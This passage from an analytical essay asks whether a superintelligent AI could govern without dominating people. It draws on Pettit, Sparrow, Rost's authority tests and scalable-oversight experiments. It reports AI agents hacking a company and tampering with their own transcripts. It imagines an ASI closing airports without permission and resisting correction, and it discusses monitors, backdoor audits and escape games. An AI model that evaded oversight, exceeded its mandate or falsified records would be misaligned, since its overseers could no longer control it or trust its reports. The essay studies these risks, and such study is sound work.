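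This defence suits simple software such as Robodebt's, which had no goals, but it is much less convincing for an ASI. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. He applies this test to town councils and teams of lifeguards, and a machine capable of governing a country would easily pass it, whether or not it was conscious.

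### Sparrow's argument and three replies

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly ASI would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So people should not want a friendly ASI to exist.

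Few people would dispute the first premise. The second follows if freedom means the absence of domination, but someone who agreed with Berlin would reject it, because on his view a person is free if nobody interferes with her. The third depends on the assumption that an ASI could outwit any human attempt to limit its power, which Sparrow calls an article of faith among writers on superintelligence. He adopts the assumption for the sake of argument and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence will arrive.

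One reply to the third premise is that a friendly ASI would interfere only when this served people's interests, so its power wouldn't be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power used in someone's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. The ASI might conclude that the publisher's campaign was ruining her health and stop it for her own good. Even if it were right about her health, it would have replaced her view of her interests with its own, and she could do nothing about it.

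Sparrow sees some merit in an ASI that would instead find out what people wanted and do it, carrying out the laws without making them, since AI can clearly help people to pursue their own goals. But he thinks government must be "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to its citizens and give them reasons they accept, and if they remain unconvinced, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An ASI that nobody could overthrow might consult everyone about everything, but citizens could not force it to act on what they said.

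That is a good answer if the ASI already holds power. It doesn't apply to an ASI that drafts a budget for a parliament which can reject the budget and still run the country. Such an ASI isn't governing, unless it can manipulate the parliament.

The third reply is that engineers could build the ASI so that it never wanted to harm people. Sparrow says people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it ever wanted to. For people to be free, the ASI would have to be incapable of acting against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine limited in this way would really be an agent. He also warns that making its motives permanent could make a mistake in them permanent.

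His answer is weakest here, and he admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks they therefore lack agency. Pettit also distinguishes between an agent that can interfere and the possibility that such an agent might come to exist. The first dominates the people under it now, however unlikely it is to interfere. The second is only a risk, which people should worry about in proportion to its probability. If an ASI really couldn't form a hostile wish, a hostile ASI would arguably be only a risk, like the risk that a democracy will one day fall to a tyrant.

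But an ASI could dominate people without wishing them harm. Even a machine that could never want to harm anyone would have to decide what counted as harm. It might decide that mountaineering is harmful, or that newspapers which frighten the elderly are. Permanent goodwill would prevent it from turning on people, but it could still overrule them for their own good. Sparrow's third premise therefore holds against all three replies, as long as the ASI has discretion over important choices and nobody can stop it.

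### Luck's comparison with God

Luck accepts that this would be domination and asks whether it would be so bad. He reruns Sparrow's argument with God in place of the ASI. To avoid relying on any particular religion, he uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free agent. Such an agent would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was morally best and no irrational impulse would stop it from taking that action. Luck's argument requires only a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly ASI, and who could intervene in the world even if it never has.

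He then checks whether Sparrow's points about the ASI also apply to God:

- God would interfere only with good motives, but people would have no control over the interference.
- God might consult people first, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disagreed with the result.
- God couldn't want to do anything immoral, yet people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent.
- Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

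Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly ASI. He argues that anyone who accepts all of Sparrow's premises should therefore want God not to exist, for the same reason they should want a friendly ASI not to exist. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe he does, and Luck concludes that they must reject one of the premises. He also notes Pettit's own remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic Pettit describes.

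The comparison leaves open which premise to give up, so Luck offers a separate reason to reject the first. He imagines two futures in which a friendly ASI helps people to develop technologies that transform them, and they become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligence. In one future the ASI can't act against human interests, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other the ASI can act against human interests, and it prevents the attacks. The second future is better, although the ASI dominates people in it.

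Luck proposes that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, meaning that they should have as much freedom as possible without ruling out interference by someone who would interfere only when it was right. He compares this with raising children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some arbitrary power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy, but that the arrangement should be the least dominating one available. Luck uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and says he isn't arguing that adults are like children.

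He disputes the first premise but not the third. If he is right, machines would still dominate people under a friendly ASI, but those people would have less reason to object. Sparrow's position is closer to this than his title suggests, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He insists only that they should see that prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

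It is harder to say how much less reason they would have. The comparison with God works because God is good by definition, but an ASI would be the product of a company or a government, and people would be unsure whether it was good. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly ASI would be the right kind of agent either. And someone who would dislike living under an all-powerful God can accept the conclusion that Luck expects people to resist.

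The two futures give a better reason, but only for giving someone the much smaller power to stop people from exterminating others. Republicans already accept that police may stop a murderer, provided the law controls the police. Luck's case is harder because nearly everyone has become corrupt, so no decent majority remains to control anyone. Even so, it supports giving a machine a veto over wars of extermination, which wouldn't require the machine to run hospitals or decide who may publish a newspaper.

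The analogy with parents has a similar limit. Children grow up to be their parents' equals, and until they do, a court can take them away from a violent home, but neither would be true of people governed by an ASI.

### Whether the ablest should rule

The idea that the wisest should govern goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and rejected it. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than is practically possible, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence.

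An ASI might have the knowledge Dahl asked for. Rost observes that this would force defenders of Dahl's argument to decide whether it was about the weaknesses of human beings or about government itself. If it was about human weakness, it is much weaker against a machine that can predict the effects of a tax better than any economist. But Dahl also asked for virtue, which knowledge doesn't guarantee. Predicting the effects of a decision also doesn't settle how much each effect matters. Suppose a county can afford to keep a village school or open a new cancer unit, but not both. An ASI could predict how many lives the unit would save and how many children would have a longer journey to school, but the county would still have to decide how much it valued the village.

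The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the modern case for rule by the competent. He argues that voters have shown themselves to be incompetent, and that this justifies restricting who takes part in politics. Rost describes a governing ASI as the logical extreme of this argument. Whether the argument goes that far depends on what competence means. If it means knowing more than the other candidates, nobody would be competent beside an ASI, including the well-informed voters Brennan would trust. But if it means knowing enough to do the job, people who are competent today would still be competent after an ASI arrived, just as a good family doctor is still good when a better one moves to town. Brennan's argument could then exclude ignorant voters without justifying rule by an ASI.

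David Estlund objects that knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss, and he calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Rost finds the same distinction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. The court let judges use the program to inform a sentence but not to determine it.

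Estlund's objection is more useful here than Dahl's because it doesn't weaken as machines improve. However much the ASI knows, someone can still ask what gives it the right to rule. But the objection doesn't show that people should refuse to be ruled whatever the consequences. Suppose a parliament would mishandle the response to a new virus, and a million people would die whom the ASI would have saved. The victims' families might not care much about the difference between knowing best and having the right to rule. Rost calls good results the strongest defence of government by AI and says people shouldn't dismiss it.

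People could often get the same benefits without putting the ASI in charge. The ASI could advise parliament on how to respond to the virus, and parliament could order the response. This works if parliament listens, and it preserves the right to refuse. But it preserves much less human control if members get used to approving everything, like the housing officer who signs four thousand allocations a day. A parliament that never refuses the ASI's advice might be acting sensibly, but it should occasionally test whether it is still able to refuse.

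### Whether non-domination is the right standard

No individual can resist a modern state. A citizen who refuses to pay her taxes will lose, whatever her reasons. If living under a power you can't resist is domination, then everyone is already dominated, and an ASI would only take the state's place.

Some philosophers think Pettit's theory does imply this. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that a government dominates its citizens unless they can resist it, but that a people strong enough to resist is also strong enough to dominate any one of its members. Each individual would therefore always be dominated by somebody. Niko Kolodny (2023) makes a related objection. He argues that nobody can escape domination on Pettit's theory, because any number of groups could form and overpower a given person.

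Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that Simpson's argument fails. In his own answer, Pettit distinguishes existing power from possible power. A woman's neighbours could in theory gang up on her, but until they form a group that knows it can act, no agent has that power over her. He contrasts this with a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him up if he told a particular customer to leave. They dominate that customer even if they all sit quietly. It may be hard to tell which kind of power a persecuted minority faces in a country. But an ASI's power would clearly be existing power, since the ASI would be a single agent that already existed and knew what it could do.

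Domination also comes in degrees. According to Pettit, it varies with, among other things, how severe the possible interference is, how lasting the power is, and how much difficulty or danger the interfering party would face. A prime minister who wanted to close the newspaper would have to get past judges and perhaps her own party, and would face an election within a few years. The ASI would face no comparable obstacles. So even if Simpson is right that some domination is inevitable, living under the ASI could involve much more of it.

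Kolodny would use a different standard, because he thinks people's main complaint is against subordination, which means having an inferior position to another human being. Since a state isn't a human being, it can't subordinate anyone, although its officials can. The same reasoning seems to imply that an ASI couldn't subordinate anyone either. If it treated all citizens alike and no person controlled it, they would have no human superior, and some might well prefer that to being governed by a minister who gives friends the best flats.

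This is a real advantage that non-domination alone doesn't capture. But Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable too, and his standard implies that a person with power over another can end the subordination just by being entirely well-meaning. Pettit illustrates the problem with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Even if Torvald were entirely well-meaning, Nora would still have reason to want the law changed. The publisher's complaint about the ASI is similar, and non-domination explains it better than Kolodny's standard does. This doesn't show that non-domination outweighs everything else. Pettit himself says there are other values, and a parent whose child the ASI has just cured may reasonably care more about the cure.

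### What would make an ASI's power non-arbitrary

On Pettit's account, a state dominates people if it has any of three powers, each of which citizens can limit by acting together. Being unable to escape living under a state isn't enough for domination, because no agent created the worldwide system of states or keeps it going. The table applies his account to an ASI.

| Power | How citizens limit a state's | Whether this would limit a governing ASI |
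|---|---|---|
| To force people to live under it, or stop them leaving | A constitutional right to leave | Only if there were somewhere beyond its reach |
| To treat individuals as it pleases | General laws and independent courts | It might apply laws very consistently, but courts would need a way to make it do so |
| To impose any laws it likes, provided they apply to everyone | Elections, protest and legal challenges | Only if it had to accept the result |

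An ASI might do very well on the second row, at least in practice. It wouldn't get tired or take bribes, and it could give the same answer to every applicant with the same facts. But it would be inescapable in a different way from a state, because a company or government would have put it in charge and it could keep itself there.

The third row is the most demanding. Every law disappoints somebody, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". People who lose an argument over a law should have reason to think they were unlucky, and not that a hostile or indifferent will had decided against them. They have such a reason if they share equally in controlling the government. For an ASI, this would require at least the following:

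- Rules that it couldn't rewrite, and courts and a budget office that it didn't run.
- Sources of information other than the ASI, and a way to appeal against its decisions to people who could reverse them.
- Regular votes on whether to keep it, replace it or narrow its job.

The ASI's reason for obeying would also matter. In discussing Kolodny, Pettit distinguishes between limits that a constitution forces on officials and limits that officials observe because they think they should. Only the first kind protects people from domination. Suppose the publisher won her vote and the ASI agreed to shut down. People controlled the ASI if they could have shut it down anyway, but if it could have ignored them, they got their way because it let them.

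AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost argues that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits it could overcome, unless its design made overcoming them impossible however capable it was. Nobody has demonstrated such a design. It would be very good if a superintelligence accepted limits because it valued doing so, but on Pettit's theory its power would still be arbitrary.

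A friendly ASI can govern without dominating only if people can force it to obey. Otherwise its power is arbitrary, however conscientiously it follows a constitution. Sparrow assumes that an ASI would be irresistible, so anyone who thinks it could govern without dominating has to deny that great intelligence must come with irresistible power. For example, an ASI that could design a better electricity grid but not operate one would be far more intelligent than the engineers who run the grid, yet still depend on them.

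Having several ASIs watch one another, as separate branches of government do, might also help. Rost suggests that this could ease the problem of domination. But it would help people only if they could use the rivalry between the ASIs to their own advantage. Otherwise, people could remain dominated even if no single ASI had complete control.

### Whether anyone could verify it

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people to do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its record for themselves, just as voters can see that prices have doubled without understanding monetary policy. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate government by AI, but sees two difficulties. A superintelligence might change the country so much that nobody could tell how things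 would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measurements people would use to judge it.

A good record is also weaker evidence of obedience than it looks. Suppose people order the ASI to hand over a power station once a year as a drill, and it complies 50 times in a row. If each drill were independent, a machine that would refuse one such order in twenty would have a chance of

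0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

of getting through all fifty. Half a century of perfect behaviour would therefore still leave some room for a machine that refuses 5% of the time. The real position would be worse, because an ASI could probably tell a drill from a serious attempt to remove it, and might behave differently. Looking inside the machine doesn't yet solve this. Rost notes that current methods can pick out individual features in large models but can't explain their decisions.

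People could more easily verify whether they can manage without the ASI, as they would have to if they ever voted to remove it. Inspectors can check whether a power station has working manual controls, whether the courts have their own records, and whether a hospital's staff can run it for a month with the ASI disconnected. These checks wouldn't reveal the ASI's motives, and a sufficiently capable ASI might deceive the inspectors too. But a country that failed the hospital test would know that it couldn't yet safely overrule the ASI.

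## What changes between AGI and ASI

An AGI does work that skilled people can also do, so if one ran a hospital and inspectors disconnected it for a month, the staff could probably cope as long as they had kept up their skills. For the same reason, an official with the file and enough time can follow any one of an AGI's decisions. She loses control because there are too many decisions, they come too fast, and checking them all costs too much. An ASI could make decisions that she couldn't judge even with unlimited time.

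Suppose a pensions committee takes a year to draft a reform, and an AGI works fifty times faster. The AGI needs

52 ÷ 50 ≈ 1 week.

If a government committee takes four weeks to check a draft, it can check 13 a year, while an AGI writes 50. The government can let the other 37 through unread, set up three more committees, or make the AGI wait. More committees cost money and waiting causes delays, but either option lets people check every draft that goes through. Neither helps with an ASI's draft if no committee member could ever work out whether it would bankrupt the pension fund in 2070.

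People could still check some of what an ASI did, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A patient can tell that a pill has cured her headache without knowing any chemistry, and a simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever its author. People would have the most trouble checking decisions whose effects take decades to appear, or where nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise, and governments make many decisions of both kinds.

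### Which steps of the argument need ASI

| Step | With AGI | With ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Societies hand decisions to machines | Already happens with much simpler software | More tempting, because the decisions would be better |
| They come to depend on the machines | Likely if people stop learning the work | Likely, and people may never have been able to do some of the work |
| Oversight stops being effective | In many individual cases, unless people pay for more checking or slow the machines down | Possibly for whole kinds of decision, whatever people pay |
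| Deciding for others without an effective check is domination | Doesn't depend on the machine's ability | Doesn't depend on the machine's ability |
| The machines dominate people | Usually the machines' owners or rulers would | The machines could, even against their owners' wishes |

The main change from AGI to ASI is in who could end up with unchecked power. Even if AGI gradually replaces people, somebody can usually still overrule each machine, and that person then holds the power. An ASI that could outwit its owner would hold it itself.

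The line between AGI and ASI isn't perfectly sharp, because many AGIs together might do what no single one could. If a million AGIs rewrote a country's laws, officials might understand any page they picked and still have no idea where the country was heading, just as people can follow each clause of a tax code without knowing how the whole code affects a small bakery. A million AGIs that coordinated against a government might also be very hard to stop, even if none of them was cleverer than a good civil servant.

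### Rost's six tests of authority

Rost's preprint examines what happens to the usual checks on authority when the ability gap grows this large. It sets six tests, all of which any proposal to give an AI authority must pass. Rost tries each test on a human institution, where the gap is limited, and then all six on an ASI.

| Test | What it requires | Human example | Result for an ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
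| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | The institution is open, answers questions and faces penalties | Central banks | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
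| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't do the job | EU rules that let national parliaments object to draft laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Everything else keeps working if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

Central banks show how people can oversee experts who know more than they do. A central bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its governor answers questions in parliament, and politicians choose the next governor. Legislators have their own economists and can see whether inflation has met the target. One of these checks can be weak without weakening the others. If the minutes are unclear, legislators can still ask hard questions, and a governor who dodges them may lose the job.

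An AGI could run a central bank under much the same checks as people do now. It would set interest rates only a few times a year, so economists would have time to read its reasoning. An AGI would be harder to oversee in a benefits office, where each decision is simpler but there are thousands a day.

With an ASI in charge of a central bank, people would still know whether inflation had met the target. But if inflation missed it, they might be unable to tell whether the ASI or the price of oil was to blame. Legislators might not understand the ASI's testimony, and the ASI would have no career to lose. Rost suggests limiting an ASI to fields where people can judge the results. On that view, a central bank with a single target is a better candidate than a ministry of justice.

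Correction used to depend on conditions that might not hold for an ASI. In 458 BC the Roman Senate made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it in sixteen days and resigned at once, although he could have stayed for six months. Rost points out that his advantage over other Romans was limited, that he lived among people who expected him to step down, and that he would have faced consequences if he hadn't.

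Rost gives the ASI conditions that should make the six tests fairly easy to pass. Its constitution limits it to a specific job, people have a legal right to override it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do what it is supposed to do. The ASI still fails four of the tests.

### What institutional design could repair

The ASI fails on subsidiarity because its job would tend to grow. Suppose a parliament asks an ASI to detect epidemics. It does this so well that parliament votes to let it run the hospitals too. During a bad outbreak it closes the airports without permission, and parliament approves this afterwards because it worked. Then the ASI argues that it should have a say in housing because disease spreads in crowded flats. Parliament may have good reasons at every stage, but it ends up with much less to decide.

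Rost suggests a different remedy for each kind of growth: constitutional limits that are hard to change, rules for emergencies agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide the limits of the ASI's job. A single ASI fails on resilience because it could bring down everything that relies on it. Several systems that check one another might prevent that.

These repairs are less secure than they sound. An ASI might show, perhaps correctly, that people would be better off without a limit on its job, and the limit would still have to hold. If the ASI ignored the limit, people would still face the unsolved problem of how to correct it.

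Rost thinks better institutions can't repair the failures on legitimacy and non-domination. The legitimacy argument depends on the difference between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning. The sentencing software was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, and disclosure would have solved that. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard work, but a diligent reader can follow it. An ASI's reasoning might be incomprehensible to people even with full access to it. Restricting the ASI to reasoning that people could follow might remove the advantage they wanted from it.

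On non-domination, Rost argues that the standard remedy for an institution with too much power, narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials, no longer works. If the power comes from the gap in ability, the gap remains after the reform. Rost concludes that both problems need new political theory, such as an account of legitimate government based on outcomes alone, or of limits that would hold however able the ASI is.

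Much of this assumes that an ASI's reasoning would be incomprehensible. Rost accepts that if it were merely opaque, the failure on legitimacy would become an engineering problem. An ASI might also explain its reasoning very well, but people couldn't check whether it had left out something important, just as a child can't check a teacher's explanation of why a bridge stays up.

Critics could also object that the tests come from democratic theory, so a machine that people can't understand was bound to fail. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions, and that each failure may reveal a limit of the theory as well as a problem with the ASI. The reply is reasonable, but the result shows only that an ASI couldn't satisfy these particular standards. Someone who cares only about good outcomes would want different tests.

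### Why the checks fail together

A country usually relies on several checks because each one misses things. Suppose a court, a parliament and the press each miss one bad decision in five. If they miss different ones at random, all three miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 8 bad decisions in every 1,000. If they always miss the same ones, they miss 200 in every 1,000, and the country might as well have only one check.

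Rost argues that an ASI would push checks towards the second case. Citizens couldn't assess its reasons, legislators couldn't evaluate its performance, and courts couldn't tell whether it had exceeded its powers, all because nobody could judge its decisions independently. Adding a fourth human check wouldn't help if it couldn't judge them either.

Checks on an AGI can also fail together, as the checks on Australia's Robodebt scheme did when Cabinet and the Ombudsman both relied on the department's account. But outsiders could still understand that mistake and expose it. A country can make its checks on an AGI more independent by giving them separate staff, money and information. Checks on an ASI would also need separate ways of judging what it does, which might have to come from other AI systems.

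### Weak AI systems overseeing stronger ones

Researchers can't yet test people against an ASI, but they can test weaker AI models against stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer, usually the weaker player, tries to stop an opponent's misconduct. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in every eleven games.

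They then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
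| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The success rate generally falls further as the gap widens.

A chain can help, but every link has to hold. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an equally able opponent, so it wins 91% of the time, and must now oversee a system 400 points above it. If each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, the two are evenly matched and the overseer wins half the time. With one model in between, each link succeeds 76% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds

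0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58%

of the time. With three models in between, each link succeeds 85% of the time, but there are four links, so the chain's success rate falls to 52%. Smaller steps make each link safer but add more places to fail.

The percentages are poor forecasts for a real ASI. The models misbehaved because their instructions told them to, and an AI that describes an escape in a game might be unable to carry one out. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people. Real debaters might secretly cooperate to mislead the judge. The general ratings came from a public website where people vote for the answers they prefer, a rough measure of ability. Engels and colleagues calculated the chains' success from single contests, but in reality one failure might make the next more likely.

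The differences between the games may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the auditor, mainly because more capable models were better at writing flaws that worked, though not at hiding them. Institutions may therefore have some choice about how hard oversight is. For example, a ministry might find it easier to judge an argument between two rival systems over a budget than to search a finished budget for planted flaws.

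### Whether AI can do the overseeing

People already use AI to oversee AI. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reports that independent investigators needed AI to analyse a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. It also reports that Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, thinks human abilities are inadequate for monitoring AI agents.

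This can work well when there are simply too many decisions for people to review. In the earlier example, the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day, 100 of them wrong, and its five reviewers can read 240 files a day. Suppose an AI checker reads everything and flags 200 files, including 80 of the wrong ones. The reviewers can read every flagged file and correct up to 80 errors a day, whereas a random sample would show them two or three. They can also read 40 of the 9,800 files that the checker passed. Those 9,800 files contain 20 errors, so the reviewers should find one about every twelve days. If they start finding one every two or three days, they will know that the checker has got worse.

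When an AGI makes the decisions, the reviewers don't have to trust the checker blindly, because they can recognise a wrong decision. If an ASI made them, the reviewers might read the same 40 files and be unable to tell whether the checker was right to pass them. They would have to trust the checker because another system had tested it, and trust that system because yet another had tested it, back to one that people had tested themselves. AI can therefore close much of the gap with an AGI, but with an ASI people would have to rely on the whole chain of overseers.

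Song co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with 21 others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the records an AI overseer would read.

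### How quickly AGI might lead to ASI

Chan and colleagues warn that the time between AGI and ASI may be short. They are concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does the research that improves AI and compresses years of progress into months or less. People would then have less time to learn from their mistakes with machines they understand before ASI arrives.

Once AI systems matched the best human AI researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The AI researchers would build better systems, which would do research better or faster and build better systems in turn.

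Whether this speeds up or fizzles out depends partly on a number that Chan and colleagues call *r*, the returns to research effort. Improvements in AI enlarge the research workforce, but good ideas also become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect wins and progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take

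52 ÷ 10 ≈ 5 weeks.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent the move from AGI to ASI. Experiments need computing power, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether it would run short. Some tasks may resist automation. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence of how much that would slow progress. AI is also still some way from doing all the research. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

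*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the time each round of improvement takes as crucial. In an old model by Ray Solomonoff that Ord discusses, computers do the research that doubles their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord proves that speed cannot become infinite in a finite time if every round takes at least some minimum time, however much each round achieves.

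But a minimum time doesn't make the process slow. Suppose no round in Solomonoff's model can take less than three months. The first four doublings take

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75 years,

and speed then doubles every three months, which makes it sixteen times greater each year. Growth like that would be finite, but still far too fast for a parliament that takes a year to pass a law.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this will happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed AI researchers and found them divided over whether and when an intelligence explosion could occur. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that fully automated AI research might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even without more computing power. Daniel Eth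 and Tom Davidson wrote the Forethought paper and also signed the later paper by Chan and colleagues, so the first isn't independent support for the second. According to 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on 3 October 2026 that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe that an explosion might happen soon.

No one knows how much progress separates AGI from ASI. If closing the gap would take ten years at today's pace, a tenfold acceleration would cut that to one year, but a fifty-year gap would still take five. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give societies some warning.

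Speed would make every weakness in oversight more serious. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. Suppose each new generation of AI brings a 10% risk that people lose control for good. Since

0.9⁶·⁶ ≈ 0.5,

the half-life is between six and seven generations. If a new generation arrives every year, that is more than six years. If one arrives every five weeks, it is about eight months. Australia took more than four years to stop Robodebt, and at ten times today's pace AI would advance in that time by as much as it now would in forty years.

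In an intelligence explosion, problems that people miss because there is too much work to check could also lead to systems that people can't understand. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* draws attention to the amount of automated research that people would have to supervise. If a company had 4,000 human researchers and two million AI ones, each person would have 500 to supervise. A human researcher might understand any piece of their work that she read, but she couldn't read most of it. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. If an AI researcher did so in a file that nobody opened, people would miss a problem they could have understood, and the next system might make decisions they couldn't judge.

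## Arguments that people would keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. The two computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly while people and organisations decided how to use them. They think AI's effects will take decades to unfold, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, as an incoherent idea. They offer their forecast as the median outcome and don't claim to be certain.

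### AI as normal technology

Their argument distinguishes intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but they can cross an ocean in a day because others built aircraft and airports. An AI system likewise needs bank accounts, passwords or machinery before it can do much, and an organisation can decide not to provide them. For example, if an official has to send every eviction letter, a system that drafts the letters can't evict anyone on its own, however intelligent it is.

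*AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption is slow because new methods, useful products and widespread use arrive at different times. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, gives the example of programming. A language model is a method, a code editor built on it is a product, and early adoption begins when individuals use it to make simple apps. A hospital that buys an AI product must still train its staff, satisfy its regulators and insurers, and work out who does what.

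Radiology has followed this pattern so far. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but he has since withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift towards controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. An insurance clerk who now assesses ten claims a day might instead decide how an AI should assess a thousand. She would test it on old claims, limit what it could pay out without her approval, and investigate odd cases. People would still hand over many decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that in Narayanan's version of the future, AI would make most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple.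 Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept the first step of the argument for domination, that societies hand decisions to machines, but deny the third, that oversight stops being effective.

In February 2026, in their newsletter, now also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they presented a paper on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. The gap gives firms a reason to keep supervisors. An agent that gets each step of a job right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only

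0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the figure is 98%, and a firm may decide that it no longer needs the supervisor. Unreliable agents therefore protect human control for now, but the protection will weaken as the agents improve.

The Substack writer oliviahelens made a related criticism in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but objects that they wrongly infer from AI's gradual start that it resembles earlier technologies. Control can also be lost gradually. A country that loses the ability to run its own pension system over fifty years has still lost it, although it will have had many more chances to notice.

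Narayanan and Kapoor said in September 2025 that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, according to 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. This gives individuals, organisations and governments several chances to step in, which is the best part of their argument. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face don't fit this view well, because OpenAI was still testing them. Institutions can also use their influence to reduce oversight, as the UAE may do by judging its ministers on how fast they adopt AI. The argument depends on institutions being able and willing to keep control, even when a competitor saves money by giving it up.

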